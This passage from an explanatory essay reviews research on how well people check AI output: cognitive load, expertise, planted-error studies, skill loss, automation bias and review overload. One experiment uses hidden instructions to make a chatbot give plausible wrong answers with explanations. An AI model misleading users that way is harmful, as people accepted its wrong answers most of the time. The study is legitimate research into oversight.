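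AI may not have caused the higher load. The researchers sorted tasks into only three broad types, and developers may have used AI for the hardest tasks within each type. The records also show only whether someone used AI, not how much time they spent checking its output. When asked about AI in general, the same developers tended to agree that working with it took less mental effort than working without it. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that general judgements combine many experiences and give too much weight to recent or memorable ones. Both the higher load and the general judgements could also be accurate if AI made difficult tasks easier but developers used it mainly for those tasks.

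The developers also wore wristbands, which offered a possible check on their ratings of how demanding the work was. After the researchers accounted for AI use and the type and length of the task, only variation in skin temperature helped predict the ratings, explaining about 1.4% of the differences in them. Heart rate and skin conductance added no detectable information. Movement, room temperature and emotion also affect these signals, so wristband readings cannot yet show whether a task was as demanding as it felt.

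People can also be wrong about how carefully they check. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a piece of code with the label and others saw the same code without it, so differences in quality between AI and human code could not affect the comparison.

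Participants looked longer at code with the AI label, by about 5 seconds (a third) for one six-line piece and 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line piece. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. However, their eye jumps, which tend to be shorter when people read closely, hardly changed in length. Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without examining it in more detail.

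That conclusion depends on treating short eye movements as the sign of a thorough review. Someone looking for a delocalised defect has to move between distant parts of the code, and may also spend longer thinking about a line without reading it any differently. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review, some by going back and forth to see whether the code matched it. This is a reasonable way to check code, and it gives the reviewer something else to hold in mind. The researchers had planted errors in the files but did not measure how many people found them, so nobody knows whether the extra time helped. It may have, since in an earlier experiment by Tang and colleagues, programmers who knew that code came from AI were better at checking and repairing it, though they also had a higher cognitive load.

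### The comparison nobody made

None of these five studies compared the load of checking a piece of work with the load of producing the same piece. Baum's participants only reviewed code, as did those in the eye-tracking study. White's students read code with or without help. Burelli's study came closest, because its students wrote programs both with ChatGPT and alone, but the recordings don't separate checking ChatGPT's code from the rest of their work. The SAP developers chose their own tasks. GDPval compared reviewing with doing, but it measured only time, and a task that takes less time can still be mentally demanding.

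The claim that checking AI text is more tiring than typing one's own follows quite naturally from the limits of working memory, but it has not been tested. The argument is that typing is slow enough for the writer to make one decision at a time, while someone checking AI text has to reconstruct pages of decisions at reading speed. But writing also makes demands on working memory, since the writer has to remember the plan and the previous paragraph while looking for the next sentence. Checking could also be more tiring per minute and still less tiring overall, because it usually takes less time.

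An experiment could test the prediction by randomly assigning people to write a small program or to check an AI system's version of it, with the vibrating motor measuring their load throughout. It would also have to count the errors left in the finished programs. Someone who skims the code and approves it would have a very low load, so without that count, checking would look easy.

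## How much expertise does checking take?

How hard a document is to check depends partly on what the checker already knows. Someone who knows a subject well can fit more of it into working memory. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, a chess master can put most of the pieces back from memory, while a beginner manages only a few. When the pieces are placed randomly, the master does little better than the beginner. Masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remember each group as one item.

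A health economist reading the clinic analysis would likewise see the rent, the staffing assumption and the savings as parts of a standard cost model. That would leave the economist enough attention to consider whether the model suits these clinics, while the manager would still be trying to keep the numbers in mind.

A knowledgeable checker also knows what a right answer should look like and where errors usually occur. The economist may know roughly how much closing a small clinic saves, and that such analyses sometimes count the rent as saved from the first day even though the lease has three years left. The economist can therefore check the lease first, which the manager has no reason to do.

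Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians as they judged whether six short arguments were valid proofs. The groups did not clearly differ in how long they took. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians, who spent more of theirs on the words that connect one step to the next. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason why one line follows from another.

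One argument relied on the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians and 55% of the students rejected the argument.

### Is judging a proof as hard as writing one?

*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on AI and university mathematics, distinguishes bounded from unbounded checks. A check is bounded if someone can confirm the answer without redoing the work, as with a completed sudoku, and unbounded if no such test exists. Suppose an AI system predicts a population with an exponential curve, which rises ever faster, when the right choice is a logistic curve, which levels off at a limit. While the population is far below the limit, both curves fit the data about equally well, so the checker has to know that food or space will run out to catch the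 error.

Osano argues that an unbounded check takes about as much skill as doing the task, and frequently more, because "a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid". For example, someone who knows that growth has a limit chooses the logistic curve without having to consider the exponential one in detail. A checker who receives a finished exponential model that fits the data well has to think of an alternative that the document does not mention.

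One reason to doubt the strongest version of this argument is that writing a proof usually requires more ideas to come to mind at the right time than checking one does, as Selden and Selden (2003) point out in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*. A reader can follow a clever step that they would never have invented. But proofs leave gaps, and the reader may have to prove something to fill them. In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) observed eight mathematicians and found that they sometimes constructed rigorous proofs while checking, but also reasoned informally and tried examples. Trying 9 in the flawed argument takes much less skill than writing a correct proof, provided the reader suspects the faulty line.

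Selden and Selden tested how well beginners check proofs by interviewing eight undergraduates in a proof-writing course. The students first tried to prove that if *n*² is divisible by 3, then *n* is too, and two succeeded. They then judged four arguments for the same statement by earlier students, only one of which Selden and Selden considered a proof.

At first, 15 of the 32 judgements were correct, eight were wrong and nine were "unsure". The students then reread the arguments and answered questions from the interviewer, who never told them which ones were valid. By the end, 26 judgements were correct. The share of correct judgements on the three flawed arguments rose from 42% to 75%, and all eight students accepted the valid one.

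One flawed argument proved the converse, that if *n* is divisible by 3, then *n*² is too. Most of its steps were fine, so someone checking line by line could easily miss that it proved the wrong statement. Only the two students who had proved the original statement identified this problem, which supports Osano's argument. But after an instructor's questions sent them back to the text, seven of the eight students eventually judged that the argument was not a proof, including at least five who had not managed to write a correct one themselves.

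Experts do not always agree on what counts as correct, either. Inglis and Alcock used the same four arguments, and five of their 12 mathematicians rejected the one that Selden and Selden considered valid. One complained that it had most of the ingredients of a proof but in the wrong order. The mathematicians reliably rejected arguments with clear mistakes, so their expertise helped them find errors. They disagreed about the specification, in this case how much a proof may leave the reader to fill in.

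### What a layperson can check

Some checks are limited in scope and require only that the person know what they wanted. A home cook can judge a dish by tasting it without being able to invent the recipe. Someone who has never written a program can ask an AI system for one that renames holiday photos by date, run it on a copy of the folder and see whether the names are right. Anyone with the source can check a quotation against it.

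A person who checks a result by inspecting it will miss errors that don't show. A jar of home-preserved beans can taste good and still contain the toxin that causes botulism. A program that renames photos may give every picture the right name but overwrite one of two taken in the same second. A quotation may be exact but come from a paragraph describing a view the author goes on to reject.

The extra knowledge needed to find these problems varies a lot. Checking the bean recipe requires some food science, while checking the quotation may only require reading the rest of the page. Counting the files before and after is enough to check the photos, but someone has to think of it. A layperson with a short list of the usual problems could therefore check some kinds of work nearly as well as an expert, though no such list could settle whether the clinic manager should close a site.

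### Experts and planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how often experienced people notice mistakes made by EduPanel, an AI system that rates teaching videos. Twelve people with a university degree and teaching experience watched 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. They scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Then they saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each score, and could change their own scores.

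The researchers had altered some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points. They warned participants that the assistant could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors. An error counted as caught if a participant rated their agreement with it 1 or 2 out of 5. Participants caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and gave equally low ratings to 10% of the correct outputs.

| Size of the planted error | Share caught |
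|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

Small errors were understandably hard to catch. The experts' own scores, given before they saw EduPanel's, differed from the reference scores by 0.87 points on average, so a two-point error was not far outside ordinary disagreement. But a four-point error on this scale turns the worst possible score into the best, or the reverse, and the experts still missed 45% of those.

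The false alarms matter too. If 10 of 100 outputs were wrong, checkers with these rates would flag about four of the wrong ones and nine of the 90 correct ones, so only about a third of their flags would be right.

The researchers made checking easier by keeping only planted errors that people could verify from the video without outside knowledge. But the 44% figure may be too low, because a neutral agreement rating of 3 counted as a miss even if the person had doubts. A single researcher who had seen EduPanel's comments set the reference scores, although using the experts' own average instead hardly changed how well they told planted errors from correct outputs.

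Participants rarely changed their own scores, doing so in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a correct output. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a problem without acting on it. But keeping your own score is the right response when it is correct and the AI system's is wrong. When participants did revise a score after seeing a planted error, only 17% of the revisions moved it towards the error, or about 11 of 312 judgements. Missing an error did little damage because participants had already scored the video themselves. The clinic manager has not done an independent analysis, so any error the manager misses goes to the board.

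Teaching experience also did not make the participants experts in every subject. One video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly placed DNA copying in a stage called prophase I. DNA is copied before the division begins. All 12 participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video on their own, and one commented that they did not know enough to judge. EduPanel found the mistake. A biology teacher might well have found it too, so it matters whether an "expert" reviewer knows the particular subject.

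### Why people misjudge their ability to check

The participant who admitted not knowing enough about meiosis was in a better position than the others, because someone who knows they lack the expertise can ask a biologist. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues, 2024) argues that working with AI requires a great deal of this self-assessment, which is part of metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. A person checking AI output has to judge both the output and how far to trust their own verdict on it.

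A manager who feels 75% sure of every verdict, and is right 75% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which quarter of the verdicts are wrong. Tankelevitch and colleagues therefore distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how well a person's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. A manager with good resolution would feel less sure about the cost model than about the patient counts, and would send the cost model to an accountant.

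People also tend to trust information more when it is easy to process, which has little to do with its accuracy. In one experiment that Tankelevitch and colleagues cite, people judged answers to be correct more often when the answers appeared sooner after the question. In another, people who got search results faster were more confident that they would remember the information later. AI systems produce long, readable answers quickly, so users may become too confident in both the output and their own ability to evaluate it. This was a prediction, and Tankelevitch and colleagues noted that research measuring and manipulating users' confidence in themselves was still missing for generative AI.

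Fluent prose also removes some of the usual signs of weak work. A colleague who does not understand a cost model may write vague sentences about it, use terms inconsistently or leave a section unfinished, and an experienced manager learns to look harder there. AI systems can describe a wrong cost model as clearly as a right one. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues that reviewers can catch many human mistakes because they think differently from the author, but that AI code looks plausible even when it is faulty. He offers no measurements of this difference, and human errors can look plausible too.

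Spinellis also draws on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it by asking students to rate how well they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers. The students lowered their ratings after trying to write out an explanation. People overestimate their understanding of how things work more than their knowledge of facts or procedures.

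A programmer who has to change unfamiliar code without AI will usually discover the illusion, because the change won't work. Someone reviewing an AI system's change that has already passed the automatic tests can approve it without finding out. Spinellis expects this to be worst for junior programmers, who lack the knowledge to notice what they are missing. An employer could test reviewers' understanding by asking them to explain what they approve.

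Selden and Selden saw something similar in their interviews. The students described careful methods, such as going step by step and making sure that everything had support, but their first judgements were poor. One student marked an argument as a proof and noted that it was the easiest of the four to understand, although it proved the converse instead of the intended statement.

### What happens to the skill of people who only check?

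Even if today's reviewers have the necessary knowledge, they may not keep it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over the routine part of a job, a person still has to monitor it and step in when it fails. But that skill comes from practising the routine work, so it fades when the machine does the work instead, and better automation leaves the person less prepared to take over. Osano applies this argument to mathematics students, who may never develop the skill.

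*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested that second possibility with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half were randomly assigned to use an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the concepts.

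The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 points. The effect is fairly large on either figure. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who learned without AI would outscore someone who learned with it about 70% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone with AI completed both tasks, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

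The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the part of the quiz closest to checking AI code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
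| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

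The people who had the assistant do their checking got the lowest scores and took the longest. But these groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who struggled most with Trio may have asked for the most help, so the table cannot show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores.

The experiment also does not show that existing skills fade, because it measured learning over about an hour, with the quiz immediately afterwards. Bainbridge's argument is about people who stop practising something they once did well, and testing it would mean following experienced reviewers for months or years. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect on learning to be larger with AI agents that do more of the work, since composing questions for a chatbot at least makes people think about the task.

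### When AI use teaches people something

Other experiments found that AI can help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. This means a random person from the group with access would outscore a random person from the other group about 58% of the time. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were mostly among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

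The same review includes less encouraging results. In trials with 1,222 people in total, AI improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without AI by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved the essays of their 117 participants but had no detectable effect on how much they learned.

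In all three studies that linked learning to how people used AI, participants chose whether to ask for answers or explanations. A field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Osano describes, gives better evidence because the researchers controlled what the AI would do. Among nearly a thousand secondary school students, those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better during practice than students who never had the tutor, but worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints and withheld answers did not have this negative effect, which suggests that the harm comes from getting finished answers, at least for teenagers learning mathematics.

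Calculators did not, on the whole, ruin students' mathematical ability, though teachers had feared they would. Osano attributes this to students learning the basics first and to calculators doing only a narrow range of things, so students still had to set up problems and write proofs themselves. AI systems can attempt those parts too, so Osano proposes that students should hand over only the kinds of work they can already verify independently.

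People can also learn by checking. *Scaffold Write Debug* (2026) cites a study by Powers and colleagues, which found that regularly checking proofs can help students write better ones. *Scaffold Write Debug* describes a course in which students locate an error, explain why it is wrong and rewrite the proof. That takes far more thought than approving a finished document, and people who check AI output this way may keep more of their skill than Bainbridge's argument suggests.

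## Why do people accept output they have not checked?

Someone with the time and knowledge to check AI output may still accept it unchecked. This can be a mistake or a sensible use of limited time, and a simple model that compares the effort of checking with its expected benefit helps tell which.

Suppose the clinic manager needs a short analysis. All the numbers in this example are invented. Doing it by hand takes 120 minutes and, for simplicity, never produces an error. Asking an AI system takes 5 minutes, and 30% of its outputs are wrong. Checking an output takes 40 minutes. If the manager catches an error, they redo the whole task by hand. If they miss one, dealing with it later takes *L* minutes, perhaps for corrections and a second board meeting.

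Accepting the output unchecked costs, on average,

5 + 0.3*L* minutes.

Checking costs 45 minutes including the request, plus 120 minutes for each error caught and *L* for each error missed. A manager with a 50% catch rate will catch an error in 15% of outputs and miss one in another 15%, for an average of

45 + (0.15 × 120) + 0.15*L* = 63 + 0.15*L*.

With a 90% catch rate, the average is

45 + (0.27 × 120) + 0.03*L* = 77.4 + 0.03*L*.

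The table shows the average cost in minutes for four values of *L*.

| Cost of a missed error | Accept unchecked | Check, catching 50% | Check, catching 90% | Do it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 78 | 80 | 120 |
| 300 | 95 | 108 | 86 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 305 | 213 | 107 | 120 |
| 2,000 | 605 | 363 | 137 | 120 |

With a 50% catch rate, checking is never the option with the lowest expected time. Accepting the output is fastest when a missed error would take up less than about 383 minutes, and doing the work by hand is fastest above that. With a 90% catch rate, checking is fastest when a missed error would take up between about 268 and 1,420 minutes. Given these times and this error rate, a checker has to catch at least 51% of errors for there to be any value of *L* at which checking is the best choice. The experienced teachers who reviewed EduPanel's ratings caught 44%, though on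 a very different task.

Skipping a check that would miss many errors can be reasonable. A manager who would recognise only half the errors in an AI-generated cost model should use it unchecked if little depends on it, and otherwise do the work by hand or find a better checker.

People also have more reason to skip checking as AI improves. If only 5% of outputs were wrong, even a check that catches 90% of errors would be worth doing only if a missed error meant losing more than about 1,009 minutes. People who check less as a system gets better may therefore be acting sensibly.

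The model leaves out a lot. People make errors in their own work, and they sometimes reject sound output and redo it unnecessarily. They rarely know in advance how often the output is wrong or how serious a mistake would be. They can also choose to check only the riskiest part of a document, which may take ten minutes instead of forty.

The most important omission is that someone else may bear the loss. Suppose a missed error takes 1,000 minutes of people's time, 100 from the manager and 900 from patients and staff. The manager loses 35 minutes on average by accepting the output and 80 by doing the 90% check, so the manager has a good reason to skip it. But the average total for everyone is 305 minutes with accepting and 107 with checking.

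### Three explanations that look alike

People may accept wrong output to save effort. They may also do so because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. Or they may be unable to judge the output, however hard they try.

Experiments can partly distinguish inability to judge, saving effort and automation bias as reasons people accept unchecked output. If people are unable to judge, they should do about as badly without the machine. If they are saving effort, they should check more when errors have worse consequences for them or when checking gets easier. Automation bias is the most likely explanation when people follow the machine even though they could do better alone, can easily see the contrary evidence and would benefit from using it.

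Most experiments don record enough to show why people accept a wrong answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and from reliance (whether the answer affects the person's decision). It also distinguishes trying to verify an answer from succeeding. All 18 studies in its review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. A measure of reliance can't show whether someone who accepted a wrong answer never doubted it or checked it and missed the error.

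### "Cognitive surrender"

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose AI as a third system that can replace both. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, and they looked for it in three experiments with 1,372 people.

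Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People who had it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty.

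Across all three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and gave the correct one in 19.7% of these cases, and gave a different wrong answer in the other 7.1%.

The 73.2% figure overstates how often the chatbot caused a wrong answer, because many people give the tempting wrong answer without any help. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was faulty, access to it lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of questions. If it made no difference on the other questions, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where they consulted it. They followed its wrong answer on 79.8% of those. By this rough estimate, about a third of the wrong answers they accepted replaced a right one, and the rest would probably have been wrong anyway.

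Shaw and Nave also inferred surrender from people's final answers, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, even though they tried to check.

Relying on the chatbot helped slightly on average. It was wrong about half the time, so people with access got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 45.8% for those without it. But they were also more confident in their answers (77.0% compared with 65.3%), which widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 20 points to 26. Their confidence did not clearly fall when they happened to get more faulty answers.

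### Do money and feedback make people check?

Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closest to testing whether people were saving effort. Some participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. When the chatbot was wrong, they overruled it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling good answers from bad ones rather than more suspicious in general.

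This suggests that some people in the other group could have caught the errors but did not try hard enough. However, the experiment combined money with feedback, so nobody can tell which one mattered. Feedback may have worked by showing people how often the chatbot was wrong.

Even with rewards and feedback, people were right 64.2% of the time without a chatbot but only 45.5% of the time with a faulty one. Inability can't explain this difference, because the same group did better alone. Rewards and feedback also raised accuracy by 21.8 points without the chatbot but by only 14.8 points with a faulty one, so the harm from bad advice didn't shrink. This could be automation bias, but the 20-cent reward may also have been too small to justify another minute of thought.

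The second experiment made checking harder by giving some participants only 30 seconds per question. If people were only weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, the time limit should have made them accept more wrong answers. They followed the faulty chatbot 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it, which is no clear difference.

Differences between people support more than one explanation. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, which is consistent with some lower scorers being unable to judge the answers. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, which fits automation bias better.

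### Wrong instructions next to a correct gauge

Earlier research on cockpit automation is a better test of whether people are unable to judge. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

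Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Psychologists call it an omission error when someone misses an event because the aid did not announce it, and a commission error when someone follows a wrong instruction despite contrary information.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other occasions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction.

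The students with the aid could have judged for themselves, since the group without one noticed nearly every event by reading the same instruments. Those with the aid also underestimated it, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

Saving effort remains a possible explanation. The joystick task needed constant attention, and students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (89 against 84). They were also taking part for course credit, so missing an event had almost no consequences for them. The aid changed how closely they watched the gauges, and whether the overall gain justified that change depends on the consequences of a missed event, which could be very serious in a real aircraft.

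In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested several ways to reduce these errors. Adding a second crew member or showing the word "Verify" with each instruction made no detectable difference. The "Verify" prompt asks much less of people than prompts that force them to reflect. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they did not miss fewer unannounced events.

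The design of a machine also affects whether people check its output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares how Airbus and Boeing design their cockpits. It concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots.

### Consultants who could have done it themselves

Professionals working with an early chatbot made a similar mistake. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of guidance. Each had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. Details in interviews with company insiders changed the answer, although the spreadsheet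 seemed to contain everything necessary.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Rating for coherence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 min | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 min | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to using it | 60% | 26 min | 7.3 |

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current systems fail. The comparison still helps explain why people accept wrong answers. Most consultants could solve the case without AI, so inability can't be the main reason for the drop. They also had an incentive to do well, since good performance could affect their bonuses.

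The consultants spent less time on the case when they had GPT-4, which is consistent with saving effort. Spending less time may have seemed reasonable, because GPT-4 improved the work of colleagues who used it to develop a new shoe, and nothing about the business case showed that this task was different. People who underestimate how common errors are will check too little, even if they perfectly weigh the effort of checking against the harm an error could do. The consultants who got an introduction to GPT-4 did worst, perhaps because the introduction made them more confident in using it, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

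Readers of the consultants' reports would also have had trouble spotting the wrong recommendations. Graders who did not know the right answer rated wrong recommendations as more coherent when they were written with AI than when they were written without it.

### When people accept too little

People can also end up with worse work by changing AI output that was better than their own. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their professions, such as analysing a test of two product versions or evaluating a supplier's contract. Some worked alone, and the others each used one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results from 0 to 7.

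On analysis and writing tasks that required no outside tools, people averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. Merali also had the models do these tasks alone. Their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best models scored above 6. But people who worked with a model averaged about 4.35, whether they used the weakest or the best.

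People improved the output of weak models, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, and worsened the output of the strongest ones. Merali concludes that people can improve work only if it is slightly better than their own, and that they bring much better work down towards their own level. He also suggests that they aim for a fixed standard and stop when they reach it.

Payment may have encouraged people to stop early. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable result and another $15 for a grade of 5 or higher, so a 7 paid no more than a 5. They finished faster with newer models, by about 8% for each year of progress. But the payment scheme can't explain the whole result, because the average grade was 4.35 and many people missed the bonus. Submitting the best model's answer unchanged would usually have been faster and paid better, so people who edited it probably misjudged its quality.

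Other explanations are possible. Participants wrote their own prompts and may have given the models less information than Merali did. Some may have rewritten good answers because they worried that the graders would reject text that seemed to come from a bot. The flat line is also uncertain, because the experiment spread about 500 people over 13 models and a group without AI, and could have missed a modest improvement.

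Merali's result is hard to explain as automation bias, which would have led people to submit the strong models' answers unchanged. It fits better with people being unable to judge the answers. Someone who can't tell good output from bad will accept some errors and also spoil some good work, and a rule to distrust AI more would have led people to spoil more good work.

### What people say about checking

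Most people say they check AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. An open question about whether, why and how they check AI results received 890 usable answers. Of those 890 respondents, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do. Another 24% said they check rarely or never.

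About a quarter said they compare the results with other sources, such as websites or a search engine. Some opened the links the AI provided, asked an expert or compared several AI tools. Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this will miss errors that are hard to notice, which are the ones that most need a separate check.

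Many of the reasons people gave for not checking fit the cost model. Some used AI only for entertainment or unimportant tasks, where a mistake would matter little. Others found it usually accurate, or thought checking would use up the time they had saved. A few checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the system. These can be good reasons, but only if people know how often the system is wrong. One respondent trusted AI because it has access to the whole internet, but that access does not ensure correct answers.

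These answers do not contradict Shaw and Nave's results. Someone who checks "sometimes" can still accept most of the wrong answers they get. Respondents also decided for themselves what counts as checking, and some may have counted reading the answer once and finding it plausible. In the experiments, people had to judge the answers by reasoning, and the online participants were instructed not to use outside help, which ruled out the web searches many respondents described.

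Still, the 75% reflects what people say about their habits, not how often they catch errors. The programmers in the eye-tracking experiment also said they had reviewed code labeled as AI-generated more thoroughly, but their eye movements hardly changed. Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording what people do, such as whether they open a source or revise an answer. Companies already have some of these records, including silent approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a change without a written comment. However, a silent reviewer may still have read the change carefully.

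### Does accountability make people check?

If people skip checks because someone else bears the loss, making them accountable should help. Courts have moved some of the loss back to the people and organisations that use AI. Blanchard and colleagues describe how judges in several countries have penalised lawyers for submitting AI-generated documents with invented citations. A Canadian tribunal also held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

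The best-known evidence comes from pilots, and it is weaker than summaries often suggest. In *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots of highly automated aircraft flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. When the researchers looked at the results afterwards, however, pilots who felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and less likely to make errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) similarly found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

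Feeling accountable therefore goes together with checking, but may not cause it. Careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. The researchers tested for a causal effect by imposing accountability, and did not find one. An employer who makes the clinic manager sign the analysis may not make the manager feel accountable in the way the more careful pilots did.

Accountability also doesn't give someone the knowledge to judge the output. In the cost model, a manager who bears the full loss from serious errors but catches only half of them still should not rely on checking. Doing the work by hand would be better, if the manager can do it.

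## What happens to review when AI multiplies output?

So far, the clinic manager has faced one document too complex to check in an evening. People can also run out of capacity because there are too many documents to read, even if none is difficult. If every department in the clinic group starts sending AI-written proposals, the manager may be able to understand each one but have time to read only half.

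A large volume also makes errors harder to find, because it leaves less time for each item. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week to check 20 documents, or 30 minutes each, and two of the documents contain a serious error. If an error takes 15 minutes to find on average, Lijo's search model gives a catch rate of 86%, and the reviewer misses about 0.3 errors a week. Now suppose AI doubles the number of documents and the share with errors stays the same. The reviewer has 15 minutes for each document, the catch rate falls to 63%, and the reviewer misses about 1.5 errors a week. In this example, doubling the output leads to more than five times as many missed errors. Detection may fall most for delocalised defects, because a reviewer who stops before understanding how the parts fit together is unlikely to find one.

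Besides reading faster, overloaded reviewers can let a queue build up, leave some items unread, pass some to a machine or limit how much people send them.

### A company that ordered twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of this choice, from an unnamed software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the version everyone uses. The study draws on records of 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and on logs of who used AI coding tools each month.

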